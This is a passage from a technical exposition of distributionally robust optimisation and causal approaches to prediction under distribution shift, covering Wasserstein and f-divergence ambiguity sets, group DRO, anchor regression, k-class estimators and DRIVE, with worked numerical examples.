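The third ancestor is robust statistics, though the similarity can mislead. Peter Huber, who coined the term "distributional robustness", wanted estimators to resist outliers, because some of the observed data may come from a contaminating source. In DRO, the analyst trusts the training data and worries about future data. Kuhn and colleagues note that many estimators in robust statistics come from taking the best distribution in the set rather than the worst. Robust statistics therefore reduces the influence of an extreme case, while DRO increases it.

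### The Wasserstein distance

A neighbourhood of the observed data requires a measure of distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance is based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Kuhn and colleagues picture two piles of sand and a plan for reshaping one into the other. Formally, the plan is a coupling, a joint distribution γ of a starting point (X, Y) and an end point (X′, Y′) that has P as its first marginal and Q as its second. The 2-Wasserstein distance W₂ uses the cheapest plan when the cost of a move is its squared length:

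W₂(P, Q)² = min over couplings γ of E_γ[‖(X, Y) − (X′, Y′)‖²]

Suppose a single variable has half its probability on 0 and half on 2 under P, and half on 1 and half on 5 under Q. Moving 0 to 1 and 2 to 5 gives an average squared distance of (1 + 9)/2 = 5, while moving 0 to 5 and 2 to 1 gives (25 + 1)/2 = 13. Plans that split the probability at a point fall between these values, so W₂² = 5 and W₂ ≈ 2.24. Splitting is sometimes unavoidable, because a plan that sends each point to a single destination may not exist, for instance when Q has more points than P (Gunsilius, 2025, *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data*).

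A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a given distance of the training data. Here the radius ρ bounds the squared distance, so the ball is the set of all Q with W₂(Q, P_n)² ≤ ρ, where P_n puts probability 1/n on each observed case. Qu and Kwon state the bound on the distance itself, but the penalty they derive follows from bounding its square. The bound applies to the average squared movement, so a few cases can move far if the rest stay where they are. With 100 cases and ρ = 0.25, the adversary could move one case a distance of 5.

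### Least squares over a Wasserstein ball

It may seem hopeless to search over all the distributions in such a ball. For linear predictors with squared loss, however, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, proved that the worst case has a simple formula. Write MSE(β) for the mean squared error on the training data and eᵢ = Yᵢ − βᵀXᵢ for the residual of case i. If both X and Y may move, then

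max over Q of E_Q[(Y − βᵀX)²] = (√MSE(β) + √(ρ(‖β‖² + 1)))²

The proof first replaces the adversary's budget with a price. Suppose the adversary may move cases as far as it likes, but pays t per unit of average squared movement and receives a fixed allowance of tρ. An adversary who stayed within the original budget would pay at most tρ, so this new arrangement is at least as good for the adversary at every price. Its value is therefore never below the true worst case. A duality theorem shows that at the best price the two are equal:

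worst case = min over t ≥ 0 of { tρ + (1/n) Σ max over Δᵢ of [(new residual of case i)² − t‖Δᵢ‖²] }

This helps because the adversary can now deal with each case separately. Moving case i by Δ = (u, v), where u is the change in X and v the change in Y, changes its residual by v − βᵀu. That is the inner product of Δ with the vector (−β, 1), whose length is K = √(‖β‖² + 1). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a move of length d can change the residual by at most Kd, and it does so when Δ points along (−β, 1) or directly against it. The adversary therefore chooses d to maximise

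(|eᵢ| + Kd)² − td²

If t is less than K², this grows without limit as d grows. If t is greater than K², the best distance is d = K|eᵢ|/(t − K²), and the maximum is eᵢ² · t/(t − K²). Averaging over the cases leaves a problem in one variable:

min over t > K² of { tρ + MSE(β) · t/(t − K²) }

Setting the derivative to zero gives t = K² + K√(MSE(β)/ρ), and substituting this back gives (√MSE(β) + K√ρ)², which is the formula. Taking the square root does not change which β is best, so the robust predictor solves

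minimise over β: √MSE(β) + √(ρ(‖β‖² + 1))

This is root mean squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. Statisticians had long used such penalties, called regularisation, to keep a model from fitting the noise in a small sample. The theorem gives them a second interpretation, as protection against a particular form of shift.

Suppose the training MSE is 1, the slope on a single input is 2 and ρ = 0.25. The penalty is √(0.25 × 5) ≈ 1.118, so the worst-case squared error is 2.118² ≈ 4.49. The derivation also shows that the worst distribution moves each case in proportion to its residual, so the largest errors grow the most. A case whose outcome is 1 above its prediction moves a distance of 0.5. Its input falls by 0.447, which lowers the prediction by 0.894, and its outcome rises by 0.224, so the residual grows from 1 to 2.118.

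The analyst can respond by choosing a flatter line. With an input of mean 0 and variance 1, an OLS slope of 2, and a noise variance of 1, the training MSE at slope b is 1 + (b − 2)², and the robust slope is about 1.54. Using the robust slope instead of the OLS slope lowers the worst-case error from 4.49 to 4.08 but raises the training error from 1 to 1.21. Qu and Kwon's DRIVE applies the same penalty to two-stage least squares.

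### Fixing the outcome does not give covariate shift

Blanchet and colleagues also treat a ball in which moving Y has infinite cost. The vector (−β, 1) then reduces to β, and the penalty becomes √ρ‖β‖. In the numerical example it falls from 1.118 to 1, and the worst-case error of the line with slope 2 falls from 4.49 to 4. Oddly, the smaller set flattens the line more: the robust slope is now about 1.42 instead of 1.54. Part of the first penalty comes from movements in Y, which hurt every line equally, so reducing the slope brings less relief. (If we measure a move by the largest change in any one input, the penalty becomes √ρ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The method is then the square-root lasso, which can set some coefficients to exactly zero.)

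A set in which only the inputs move differs from covariate shift. When the adversary moves a case from x to x′, the case keeps its old outcome, whereas under covariate shift a case at x′ would have an outcome drawn from P(Y|X = x′). The ball therefore holds the overall distribution of Y fixed and lets P(Y|X) change. Duan and colleagues use a rule of this kind for what they call covariate shift, measuring movement in a model's internal representation of the inputs. Keeping the outcome fixed is reasonable for photographs, because a cow is still a cow when the background changes from grass to snow. It is less reasonable for house prices, because a house that doubled in size would not normally keep its price.

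A ball in which both X and Y move is even further from covariate shift. In a noiseless version of the parabola example, with training inputs on [0, 1] and target inputs on [1, 2], the optimal transport plan moves each case from x to x + 1 and its outcome from x² to (x + 1)², so the squared Wasserstein distance is 1 + 13/3 = 16/3. If an analyst knew this number and set ρ = 16/3, the ball would just reach the target. (The intercept adds nothing to the penalty, because moving a case does not affect it.) The robust line would have a slope of about 0.12, compared with 1 for the OLS line and 3 for the best line for the target. Its mean squared error in the target population would be 4.2, against 1.3 for OLS.

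The guarantee holds, since the robust line's error is below its upper bound of 6.7. The bound for OLS is 11.2. But nearly all the distributions in the ball violate Y = X², and guarding against them makes the robust line less accurate on the distribution that matters. A developer who believes that only P(X) will change has good reason not to use this set, even if the radius is exactly right.

### Reweighting the observed cases

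Another family of ambiguity sets leaves every case where it is and changes only how much each one counts. An f-divergence measures how far the density ratio r = q/p is from 1:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(r(X, Y))], where f is convex and f(1) = 0

Here f is a fixed function of the ratio r, not the predictor. The divergence is Kullback–Leibler when f(r) = r log r and χ² when f(r) = (r − 1)². In a sample, this becomes importance weighting in which the adversary chooses non-negative weights rᵢ to maximise the weighted loss (1/n) Σ rᵢℓᵢ, provided that the weights average 1 and the average of f(rᵢ) is at most δ.

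For the χ²-divergence and a moderate δ, the worst case is the average loss plus √δ times the standard deviation of the losses. If four cases have losses of 0, 0, 1 and 3, the average is 1 and the variance is 1.5. With δ = 0.5, the worst-case weights are 0.42, 0.42, 1 and 2.15, and the worst-case loss is 1.87. Minimising the worst case therefore means minimising the average loss and the spread of the losses together.

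Kuhn and colleagues explain that the f-divergence balls researchers usually use contain only distributions on the points already observed. If the training data come from [0, 1], no such ball contains the target population on [1, 2], however large δ is. A large enough Wasserstein ball does contain it. The 2016 paper on the Wasserstein distance argues more generally that f-divergence balls are often not rich enough to include the relevant distributions. Reweighting does have the advantage that it adds no new cases, so every distribution on the noise-free parabola's points still satisfies Y = X². With noisy outcomes this advantage disappears, because the weights depend on Y as well as X. Among patients with identical records, for example, the adversary can give more weight to those who fell ill, which changes P(Y|X).

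### When robust classification changes nothing

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, raised a more basic objection to f-divergence balls. They proved that, when the aim is to minimise the error rate, the classifier that best guards against every reweighting in the ball is the same one that is best for the training distribution.

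The main reason is that the loss takes only two values, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The adversary wants more weight on the wrong answers and gains nothing by favouring one wrong answer over another. Because f is convex, replacing the weights on all the wrong answers by their average, and doing the same for the right answers, keeps the weights inside the ball and leaves the weighted loss unchanged. The adversary therefore needs only two numbers, a weight r₁ for wrong answers and r₀ for right ones. If the classifier's training error rate is p, the adversary's problem is to

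maximise p·r₁ subject to p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀ = 1 and p·f(r₁) + (1 − p)·f(r₀) ≤ δ

This problem depends on the classifier only through p. Hu and colleagues show that the solution rises strictly with p until it reaches 1, so ranking classifiers by worst-case error is the same as ranking them by training error.

Classifier A, the predictor from the earlier age example, has error rates of 5% for under-25s and 30% for everyone older. Classifier B has error rates of 12% and 15%. When 90% of people are under 25, the average error rate is 7.5% for A and 12.3% for B. For a χ² ball, the worst-case error is p + √(δp(1 − p)), where p is the average error rate. With δ = 1 this gives 34% for A and 45% for B, so the robust criterion favors A. Yet B does better in any population where fewer than about 68% of people are under 25. The criterion does not account for A's higher error rate among older people because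 it depends only on the average error rate.

In practice, software fits classifiers with a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss, which the proof above does not cover. Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems for such losses. One assumes that the class contains every possible classifier and that the training distribution is known exactly. It shows, for a broad family of standard losses, that wherever the worst-case distribution puts any weight, the robust classifier predicts the label that is most probable in training. If it predicted some other label at x, the adversary must have been giving that label extra weight. Shifting a little of this weight to the more probable label would increase the loss, since the classifier gets that label wrong. The shift would also make the weights more equal, which keeps them in the ball, so the original distribution could not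 have been the worst case.

The other theorem covers finite samples and limited classes of classifiers, with a single numerical score as the prediction. It shows that a robust fit is also an ordinary fit with a steeper loss, which rises faster for badly predicted cases, as the exponential loss does compared with the logistic. Under mild conditions the steeper loss is still a valid substitute for the error rate, so the robust fit still targets the best classifier for the training distribution. This result is weaker than the one for the error rate itself, because two valid losses can lead to different classifiers when the class is limited. A robust linear classifier can therefore differ from the ordinary one. The theorem removes the reason to expect this difference to help under a shift, but it does not prove that it never will.

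The main argument does not apply to regression, because people usually judge a regression by the same loss they fit it with, and squared errors take many values. Two predictors with the same average squared error can have very different spreads, which the adversary can exploit, so the robust fit does lower the worst-case squared error. However, Hu and colleagues warn that it can be extremely sensitive to outliers. Suppose we want one number to predict for ten people. Nine have an outcome of 0, and the tenth is recorded as 10 because of a typing error. The median is 0 and ordinary least squares gives 1. With a χ² ball and δ = 0.5, the robust answer is 3.1, because the adversary gives extra weight to the typing error.

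### Sets with more structure

According to Hu and colleagues, the problem arises because the adversary can choose a separate weight for every case. They instead divide the training cases into groups z and let only the groups' shares change, keeping p(x, y|z) fixed. The adversary then chooses one weight w(z) per group, and the worst-case loss under the χ²-divergence is the average loss plus √δ times the standard deviation of the group losses. With two age groups and δ = 1, the share of people aged 25 and over can rise from 10% to 40%. Classifier A's worst-case error is then 15% and B's is 13.2%, so B now does better on the robust criterion.

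If the shares may change without limit, the adversary puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. This gives the usual form of group DRO:

minimise over f: max over groups g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | group g]

The expected loss under any mix of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. That largest loss is 30% for A and 15% for B. The guarantee covers conditional shifts as well as covariate shifts, if they come from a change in the mix of groups. If the groups in the earlier employment example are people with and without degrees, group DRO protects against a change in the share of graduates even when the predictor uses only age. The analyst needs to know people's education in the training data, but not when using the predictor.

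Hu and colleagues insist that the analyst must choose the groups from knowledge of the likely shift. They suggest class labels, subcategories of a label, or the time and place of data collection. They fitted linear classifiers to eight data sets and let the shares of the classes change. On the Adult data set, ordinary fitting and the unstructured ball both had a worst-case error of 30.4%, against 19.1% for the structured method, but the structured method raised ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. On the Satimage data set, it raised ordinary error from 25.2% to 32.2% without improving the worst-case error, which stayed at about 39.5%. These tests used the same kind of shift and the same δ as the training, so they show how the method performs when the analyst has guessed the shift correctly.

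Duan and colleagues also add structure, but they do it by limiting the two kinds of shift separately. One radius limits how far the inputs may move, and the other limits how far the relation between X and Y may drift towards the relation in another part of the training data, such as an earlier period. They measure this drift by the loss of a model fitted to that part. An analyst can then allow a large change in customers and a small change in behaviour, which a single ball does not permit. However, the analyst must now choose two radii instead of one, and a set that is too broad still makes the predictor needlessly cautious, while one that is too narrow misses the shift.

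For covariate shift proper, the adversary should be able to reweight inputs but not outcomes given inputs. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, developed a version of this kind, which minimises the loss on the worst subpopulation of at least a given size. If subpopulations must make up at least a share α of the training population, the density ratio of the inputs can be at most 1/α, and the problem becomes

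minimise over f: max over q with q(x)/p(x) ≤ 1/α of ∫ E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | X = x] q(x) dx

The analyst does not have to name the groups in advance. The formula contains the average loss among people with the same inputs, which is hard to estimate because the data usually contain only one outcome for each combination of inputs. Using the individual losses instead would bring back the joint ball, in which the adversary picks out people whose outcomes happened to be unusual. Duchi and colleagues give a convex procedure for the restricted problem, with a finite-sample guarantee that does not assume a particular form for the distribution.

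This restriction also limits what DRO can add. If the model is correctly specified, the robust and ordinary predictors coincide with enough data, just as weighted and unweighted fits do. They differ when the model is misspecified, as with the straight line through the parabola. On [0, 1], the OLS line's largest squared error, apart from noise, is 1/36. As α approaches 0, the robust line approaches x − 1/8, which lowers the largest squared error to 1/64 but raises the average squared error in the training population by 31%. That may suit an analyst who expects an unknown new mix of inputs between 0 and 1. If the target inputs lie between 1 and 2, the robust line does little better than the OLS line, with an average squared error of 1.26 compared with 1.34.

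## Predicting from causal relations: least squares, instruments and anchor regression

A Wasserstein ball includes many distributions that no real process would produce. Another way to choose an ambiguity set is to model how the data arise and ask which parts of that process could change. In the training-course example, a new lottery might allocate places differently, but the course would have the same effect on someone who attends. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, build the set from such interventions, which change the equations for some variables and leave the rest unchanged. The target population can then be far from the training data by any ordinary measure of distance.

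The earlier instrument example, with some noise added to the outcome, shows what can be gained and lost this way. Let Z, H and e be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

X = Z + H

Y = X + H + e

Here X is attendance at the course, Y is later earnings, Z is the lottery and H is unrecorded motivation. The large-sample slopes are again 1.5 for OLS and 1, the true causal effect, for TSLS. A predictor with slope b leaves the residual

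Y − bX = (1 − b)Z + (2 − b)H + e

If Z has variance v and H has variance h in the target population, its mean squared error there is

1 + (1 − b)²v + (2 − b)²h

### Why causal coefficients survive strong shifts

In the training population, OLS has an error of 1.5 and TSLS an error of 2. If the variance of Z changes to v, the OLS error becomes 1.25 + 0.25v, while the TSLS error stays at 2 because Z drops out of the residual when b = 1. The two errors are equal at v = 3, and at v = 9 the OLS error is 3.5.

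As before, a change in Z also changes P(Y|X), so it is not a covariate shift in X. The best slope for predicting Y from X is 1 + h/(v + h), which falls from 1.5 in training to 1.25 at v = 3. If the variables are normal, reweighting the training data to match the new distribution of X would still give a slope of 1.5.

As v increases, the term (1 − b)²v grows without limit for every slope except 1, so the causal slope has the smallest worst-case error if the variance of Z can take any value. According to *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023), the economist Trygve Haavelmo first formalised the underlying principle that a model which predicts Y from its direct causes still holds after interventions on other variables. The same paper credits Nicolai Meinshausen with the stronger result that the causal predictor is the only solution to the worst-case problem when the causal relation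 is linear and interventions of any strength may affect every variable except Y.

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved a related theorem that can be stated without causal language. Suppose that P(Y|X_S), the distribution of the outcome given some subset S of the inputs, is the same in every population. Then the predictor E[Y|X_S], which ignores the remaining inputs, has the smallest worst-case squared error over all populations that share this distribution. For any such population, there is another with the same joint distribution of X_S and Y whose remaining inputs are pure noise. In that second population, E[Y|X_S] has the same error as in the first and no predictor does better, so no other predictor can have a lower worst case.

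Ordinary covariate shift is the special case in which S contains all the inputs, so the theorem applies to a wider class of problems. Under the theorem, a predictor should omit inputs whose relation to the outcome is unstable, which are often consequences of the outcome. Antibiotic orders in the sepsis score may be such an input, since doctors order antibiotics because they suspect an infection. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analysed a case in which one input is a consequence of Y and the strength of that link varies between populations. If the strength varies around zero, OLS on all the inputs has a higher average error in new populations than OLS on the causes alone. If it varies around another value, OLS on the causes alone does better only when the variation is large enough.

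With several training populations, an analyst can test whether P(Y|X_S) is the same in all of them, but no test on those data can show that it will be the same in the target population. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption but doubt that anyone can say much about an unseen population without a similar assumption.

In the example with Z and H, no subset of the recorded inputs has this property, because H is hidden. The causal slope can still be the best one. Suppose an employer assigns attendance, X, at random, with the same mean and variance (2) as in the training data, and hence the same distribution if the variables are normal. X then carries no information about motivation, so the best slope is the causal one, 1. The OLS error rises from 1.5 to 2.5, while the TSLS error stays at 2. Christiansen and colleagues explain that an intervention on X leaves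 the distribution of Y given both X and H unchanged but can change the distribution of Y given X alone. Anyone who plans to use a predictor to choose X has to expect a change like this.

### What the causal slope costs

The causal slope predicts worse than OLS when the new population differs little from the training population. In the training population itself, its error is a third higher, and stronger confounding widens the gap. If X = Z + 3H and Y = X + 3H + e, the errors are 10 for TSLS and 1.9 for OLS. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019) object in *Anchor regression* that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily strong, so a predictor built for such shifts is needlessly cautious.

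These figures assume that we know the TSLS slope exactly, but in practice we have to estimate it. With one instrument and one input, the estimate is the sample covariance of Z and Y divided by that of Z and X. If the instrument is weak, the denominator can be close to zero and the estimate can be far from the true slope. Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, note that TSLS does not have a finite variance unless the instruments sufficiently outnumber the inputs. They also cite a result by Kadane that in small samples its mean squared error can exceed that of OLS, even when estimating the causal effect.

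The case for OLS is stronger when many inputs share the same confounder H. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, give the gap between the OLS and causal coefficients as Cov(X)⁻¹Cov(X, H)δ, where δ is the effect of H on Y, and note that it shrinks as the number of affected inputs grows. Suppose there are 20 inputs, each equal to H plus its own independent Z with variance 1, and Y is their sum plus H + e. H can be estimated almost exactly from the inputs together, so the OLS slopes are about 1.05 instead of 1, and the training error is 1.05 for OLS and 2 for the causal slopes. The variance of every Z would have to rise to 22 before the causal slopes predicted as well as OLS.

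### When the confounder shifts instead

In the single-input example, if the variance of Z stays at 1 and the variance of H grows to h, the OLS error is 1.25 + 0.25h and the TSLS error is 1 + h. At h = 3 these are 2 and 4. A high X is now stronger evidence of a high H than it was in training, so the best slope rises from 1.5 to 1.75, whereas the TSLS slope is below 1.5.

Under any mixture of the two changes, TSLS predicts better than OLS only if v is more than 3h. To prefer the causal slope, an analyst therefore needs grounds for expecting the inputs to vary more for reasons unrelated to the confounder, not just for expecting the target population to be different. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example with a shift in the mean of H, in which the true causal effect predicts worse than OLS however large the shift is.

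Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that shifts in the distribution of hidden confounders are common in real data, and that this helps explain why ordinary fitting on all available inputs often predicts as well as methods designed to find stable relations. Such a shift changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), which breaks the assumptions of many of those methods. They recommend adding inputs that carry information about the confounder, even if those inputs don't affect the outcome.

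Suppose that, in the example, a questionnaire measures motivation with error, giving W = H + u, where u is independent noise with variance 1. OLS on X and W gives the predictor (4/3)X + (1/3)W, whose error is 1 + (v + h + 1)/9. This error is 1.33 in training and 1.56 if either v or h rises to 3. With X alone, OLS has an error of 2 in both shifted populations, and TSLS has an error of 2 in one and 4 in the other. An analyst who can find a rough measure of the confounder may therefore gain more from using it than from choosing between OLS and TSLS.

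### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed anchor regression for shifts of limited strength. It uses anchors, which are observed variables A that may affect X, Y and H but that none of these affects, such as the date, the laboratory batch or, in the example, the lottery. The analyst needs the anchors in the training data but not when making predictions. For each candidate b, a linear regression on A splits the residual into a part that A explains and a part that it does not:

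minimise over b: E[(unexplained part of Y − bᵀX)²] + γ E[(explained part of Y − bᵀX)²]

When the anchor is a label, the explained part is the mean residual for each label. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) labels each patient's record by the data set it comes from. Suppose two hospitals are equally common, and a predictor is too low by 1 on average in one and too high by 1 on average in the other, with a residual variance of 4 within each. Its ordinary mean squared error is 5. With γ = 3, the objective is 4 + 3 × 1 = 7. This is also the expected mean squared error in a new hospital where predictions are too high or too low by √3 on average and the residual variance is still 4.

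At γ = 1 the two parts add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is OLS. As γ grows, it approaches TSLS with the anchors as instruments. At γ = 0 it ignores all variation due to the anchors, which statisticians call partialling out. In the example with Z as the anchor, the explained part of the residual is (1 − b)Z, so the objective is

1 + (2 − b)² + γ(1 − b)²

and the best slope is b = 1 + 1/(1 + γ). With γ = 3 the slope is 1.25, and the error in a population where Z has variance v is 1.5625 + 0.0625v.

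| Predictor | Slope | Error in training | Error if Var(Z) = 3 | Error if Var(Z) = 9 | Error if Var(H) = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partialling out (γ = 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| OLS (γ = 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 3) | 1.25 | 1.625 | 1.75 | 2.125 | 2.75 |
| TSLS (γ → ∞) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

At v = 3, anchor regression has an error of 1.75, the lowest of any linear predictor, while OLS and TSLS both have an error of 2. Anchor regression beats both for any v between about 1.7 and 7. In the training population, its error is 8% higher than that of OLS.

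### The worst case that anchor regression guards against

The guarantee holds for a linear model in which the inputs, outcome and hidden variables may all affect one another:

(X, Y, H) = B(X, Y, H) + ε + MA

The matrix B contains the effects of these variables on each other, M describes how the anchors shift each of them, and ε is noise that is independent of A. In a new population, some other shift δ takes the place of MA, and everything else stays the same. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that for every b the anchor regression objective is exactly

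max over δ of E_δ[(Y − bᵀX)²], subject to δδᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ

The symbol ⪯ means that, in every direction, the squared shift is at most γ times the average squared shift in the training data. If δ is random, the same limit applies to E[δδᵀ].

The proof uses the linearity of the system to write the residual as wᵀ(ε + δ), where the vector w depends on b and B. The noise and the shift are uncorrelated, so the mean squared error is E[(wᵀε)²] + (wᵀδ)². The first term is the part of the training error that the anchors do not explain. The constraint limits the second term to γ E[(wᵀMA)²], which is γ times the part that the anchors explain, and some shift in the set reaches this limit.

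In the example, Z affects only X directly, so γ = 3 covers any variance of Z up to 3. It also covers a constant shift of up to √3 ≈ 1.73 in everyone's attendance. OLS is the case γ = 1, so its guarantee covers only shifts no stronger than those in the training data.

This set gets its shape from differences already present in the training data, unlike a Wasserstein ball, which DRIVE applies to TSLS. The analyst chooses only the set's size. The set also contains realistic shifts in P(Y|X), because a change in Z alters P(Y|X) exactly as the equations imply.

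Whether anchor regression moves the slope toward or away from the causal effect depends on what the anchor affects. Suppose the analyst has no record of the lottery but knows each person's region, and regional differences account for half the variance of motivation. With γ = 3, the slope rises from 1.5 to 1.67, away from the causal effect. If the regional part of motivation's variance then triples, the error is 1.67 for anchor regression, 1.75 for OLS and 3 for the causal slope.

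Rothenhäusler and colleagues assumed that the noise is independent of the anchors, which rules out patients being harder to predict in some hospitals than in others. Londschien (2026) proved in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* that the theorem needs only uncorrelated noise and anchors, so the amount of noise can vary between environments. The guarantee then refers to noise averaged over the training environments, so the error in one unusually noisy hospital can exceed the bound. Anchor regression penalises only each environment's mean residual. This is an advantage over group DRO, which gives extra weight to an environment with a high loss even when the cause is noise that no predictor could remove. Londschien also proposes a variant that penalises the average over the worst environments instead of all of them.

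### An older family of estimators

Econometricians had been using the same formula for decades. In 1958 Henri Theil introduced the k-class estimators, which can be written as the solution to

minimise over b: (1 − κ) · (OLS loss) + κ · (TSLS loss)

for κ between 0 and 1. The OLS loss is the mean squared residual, and the TSLS loss is the mean square of the part of the residual that the instruments explain. At κ = 0 this is OLS and at κ = 1 it is TSLS. For κ below 1 it is anchor regression with γ = 1/(1 − κ), so γ = 3 corresponds to κ = 2/3. Rothenhäusler and colleagues credit Martin Emil Jakobsen with noticing the connection.

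Econometricians wanted the causal effect, so they usually let κ approach 1 as the sample grew. If κ stays fixed below 1, the estimate generally converges to something else, and its use was unclear. Jakobsen and Peters identified one use, which is prediction when the instruments shift. They proved that for any fixed κ with 0 ≤ κ < 1, the estimator converges to the linear predictor with the smallest worst-case error over instrument shifts up to 1/(1 − κ) times as strong, in mean square, as those in training. Some of the instruments can also be inputs to the predictor. The theorem holds even when there are too few instruments to identify the causal effect, but it does not cover methods that choose κ from the data.

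These theorems don't determine which γ to use, because that depends on how strong the future shift will be. If X, Y and A are jointly normal, γ also corresponds to a percentile of the mean squared error given A. Minimising the objective with γ = 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile, and using γ = 3 minimises roughly the 92nd. This correspondence comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For data that are not normal, Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend cross-validation that holds out whole anchor levels, such as entire days or hospitals, and picks the γ that minimises a chosen percentile of the error across them. This works to the extent that future differences resemble past ones.

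Jakobsen and Peters propose a different rule, PULSE, which increases the penalty from zero only until a statistical test no longer rejects the hypothesis that the residuals are uncorrelated with the instruments. When the instrument is weak, the test has little power, so the estimate stays close to OLS and avoids the erratic behaviour of TSLS. PULSE is meant for estimating causal effects, and the penalty it selects depends on the sample size and the strength of the instrument, not on the size of any expected shift.

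Small environments also limit how much protection a large γ can provide. The squared mean residual in a sample of n cases overestimates the true one by the residual variance divided by n, so the penalty on the mean also penalises noise. Londschien shows that when environments are of equal size, the effective γ cannot exceed the number of cases in each, such as 20 for hospitals with 20 patients each, however large a value the analyst enters.

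### When the instrument affects the outcome directly

The exclusion restriction, which analysts cannot fully test, matters much less for anchor regression than for TSLS. Suppose that employers are impressed by lottery winners, so that Z also affects earnings directly:

Y = X + H + 0.5Z + e

The causal effect of X is still 1, but the TSLS slope is now 1.5. More data cannot reveal the mistake. Because Z = X − H, we can rewrite the equation as

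Y = 1.5X + 0.5H + e

In this world, the course has an effect of 1.5, motivation matters half as much and the instrument is valid. The two worlds produce identical data on Z, X and Y, so nobody can tell from those data which effect is true.

The two worlds also behave the same way when the distribution of Z changes, which is the only change the guarantee covers. The TSLS slope of 1.5 leaves the residual 0.5H + e, so its error is 1.25 for every v. The true causal slope of 1 leaves the residual 0.5Z + H + e, so its error is 2 + 0.25v, which is higher than the TSLS error and increases with v. OLS has a slope of 1.75 and an error of 1.0625 + 0.0625v. At v = 3, OLS and TSLS both have an error of 1.25, while anchor regression with γ = 3 has an error of about 1.19.

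So TSLS is robust to changes in Z because its residual is uncorrelated with Z, whether or not its slope is the causal effect. But the two worlds differ in what happens when someone sets X directly, so estimating the course's effect on people randomly assigned to it still requires a valid instrument.

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, show how much the robust and causal coefficients can differ. In their simulation, one input causes Y, with a coefficient of 1, and the other is an effect of Y, so its causal coefficient is 0. In the second of two training environments, an outside influence shifts Y and both inputs. The most stable coefficients across the two environments are 0.44 and −0.92. One condition for the stable and causal coefficients to coincide is that the mean of Y given its causes is the same in both environments, and the shift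 in Y violates this condition.

### Where the protection ends

The theorem requires a linear system, which matters most under the strong shifts that make causal predictors attractive. At v = 9, many people have values of X outside the range of the training data, and the predictor works for them only because the relation stays linear there. Christiansen and colleagues prove that when interventions push X beyond its training range, no method can guarantee good predictions without strong assumptions about the shape of the relation there. Their nonlinear method, NILE, assumes that the curve continues as a straight line, which would be wrong on [1, 2] for a parabola known only on [0, 1]. Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest a nonlinear form of anchor regression but say it is harder to describe which shifts it protects against.

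Berarducci and colleagues drop the assumption that the data come from a linear system, although their predictor is still linear in its coefficients. They use two training environments and require only that the second moments (the averages of the squares and products of the variables) be finite. For a linear predictor with squared loss, these moments determine the error. Their protected set contains every population whose second moments are at most the average of the two environments' second moments plus a multiple of the difference between them. The result is exact, but it gives an analyst less reason to believe that the target population will be in the protected set than the linear model does, where every sufficiently small change in the anchors stays inside the set.

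Within the linear model, the guarantee covers only shifts in the directions in which the anchors already move the variables. If the lottery is the only anchor, no value of γ protects against a change in motivation. In the table, increasing γ from 1 to 3 raises the error under such a change from 2 to 2.75. If a single anchor moves X by one unit and H by two, the method protects only against shifts that move them in the same proportion. Data from two hospitals likewise reveal only one direction, the difference between them. Adding anchors widens the set of shifts covered, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that anchors for shifts that will never occur make the predictor too conservative.

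Measurement error in the anchors reduces the protection further. In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) studied the case where the analyst has only a noisy proxy for an anchor. If the lottery variable Z has variance 1 and the records add an error of variance 1, only half the variance in the records comes from Z. With γ = 3, the predictor is then optimal for variances of Z up to 2 instead of 3. The analyst could compensate with a larger γ if the error variance were known, but it generally can't be estimated from a single proxy. Oberst and colleagues recover the full guarantee from two proxies with independent errors, as long as each proxy responds to every direction in which the anchor varies.

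## Robust instrumental-variable estimation with a Wasserstein ball

DRIVE starts from TSLS and shrinks the slope towards zero, whereas anchor regression moves the slope between OLS and TSLS. Qu and Kwon (2024) designed DRIVE for analysts who doubt their instruments, and argue that it also predicts better in new populations. These are separate goals, because a slope close to the causal effect can still predict badly.

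### From projected data to a penalty

DRIVE first regresses both X and Y on the instrument Z and keeps the fitted values X̂ and Ŷ. Suppose Z records only whether someone won the lottery for a place on the training course. Then every winner has the same X̂, the winners' average attendance, and the same Ŷ, their average earnings. Every loser likewise has the losers' averages. Thousands of people are reduced to two distinct points, and the TSLS slope is the slope of the line through them.

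DRIVE then draws a Wasserstein ball around the projected data and looks for the slope with the smallest worst-case squared error in that ball. The duality result for ordinary least squares carries over, with fitted values in place of the raw data:

minimise over β: √[(1/n) Σ (Ŷᵢ − βᵀX̂ᵢ)²] + √(ρ(‖β‖² + 1))

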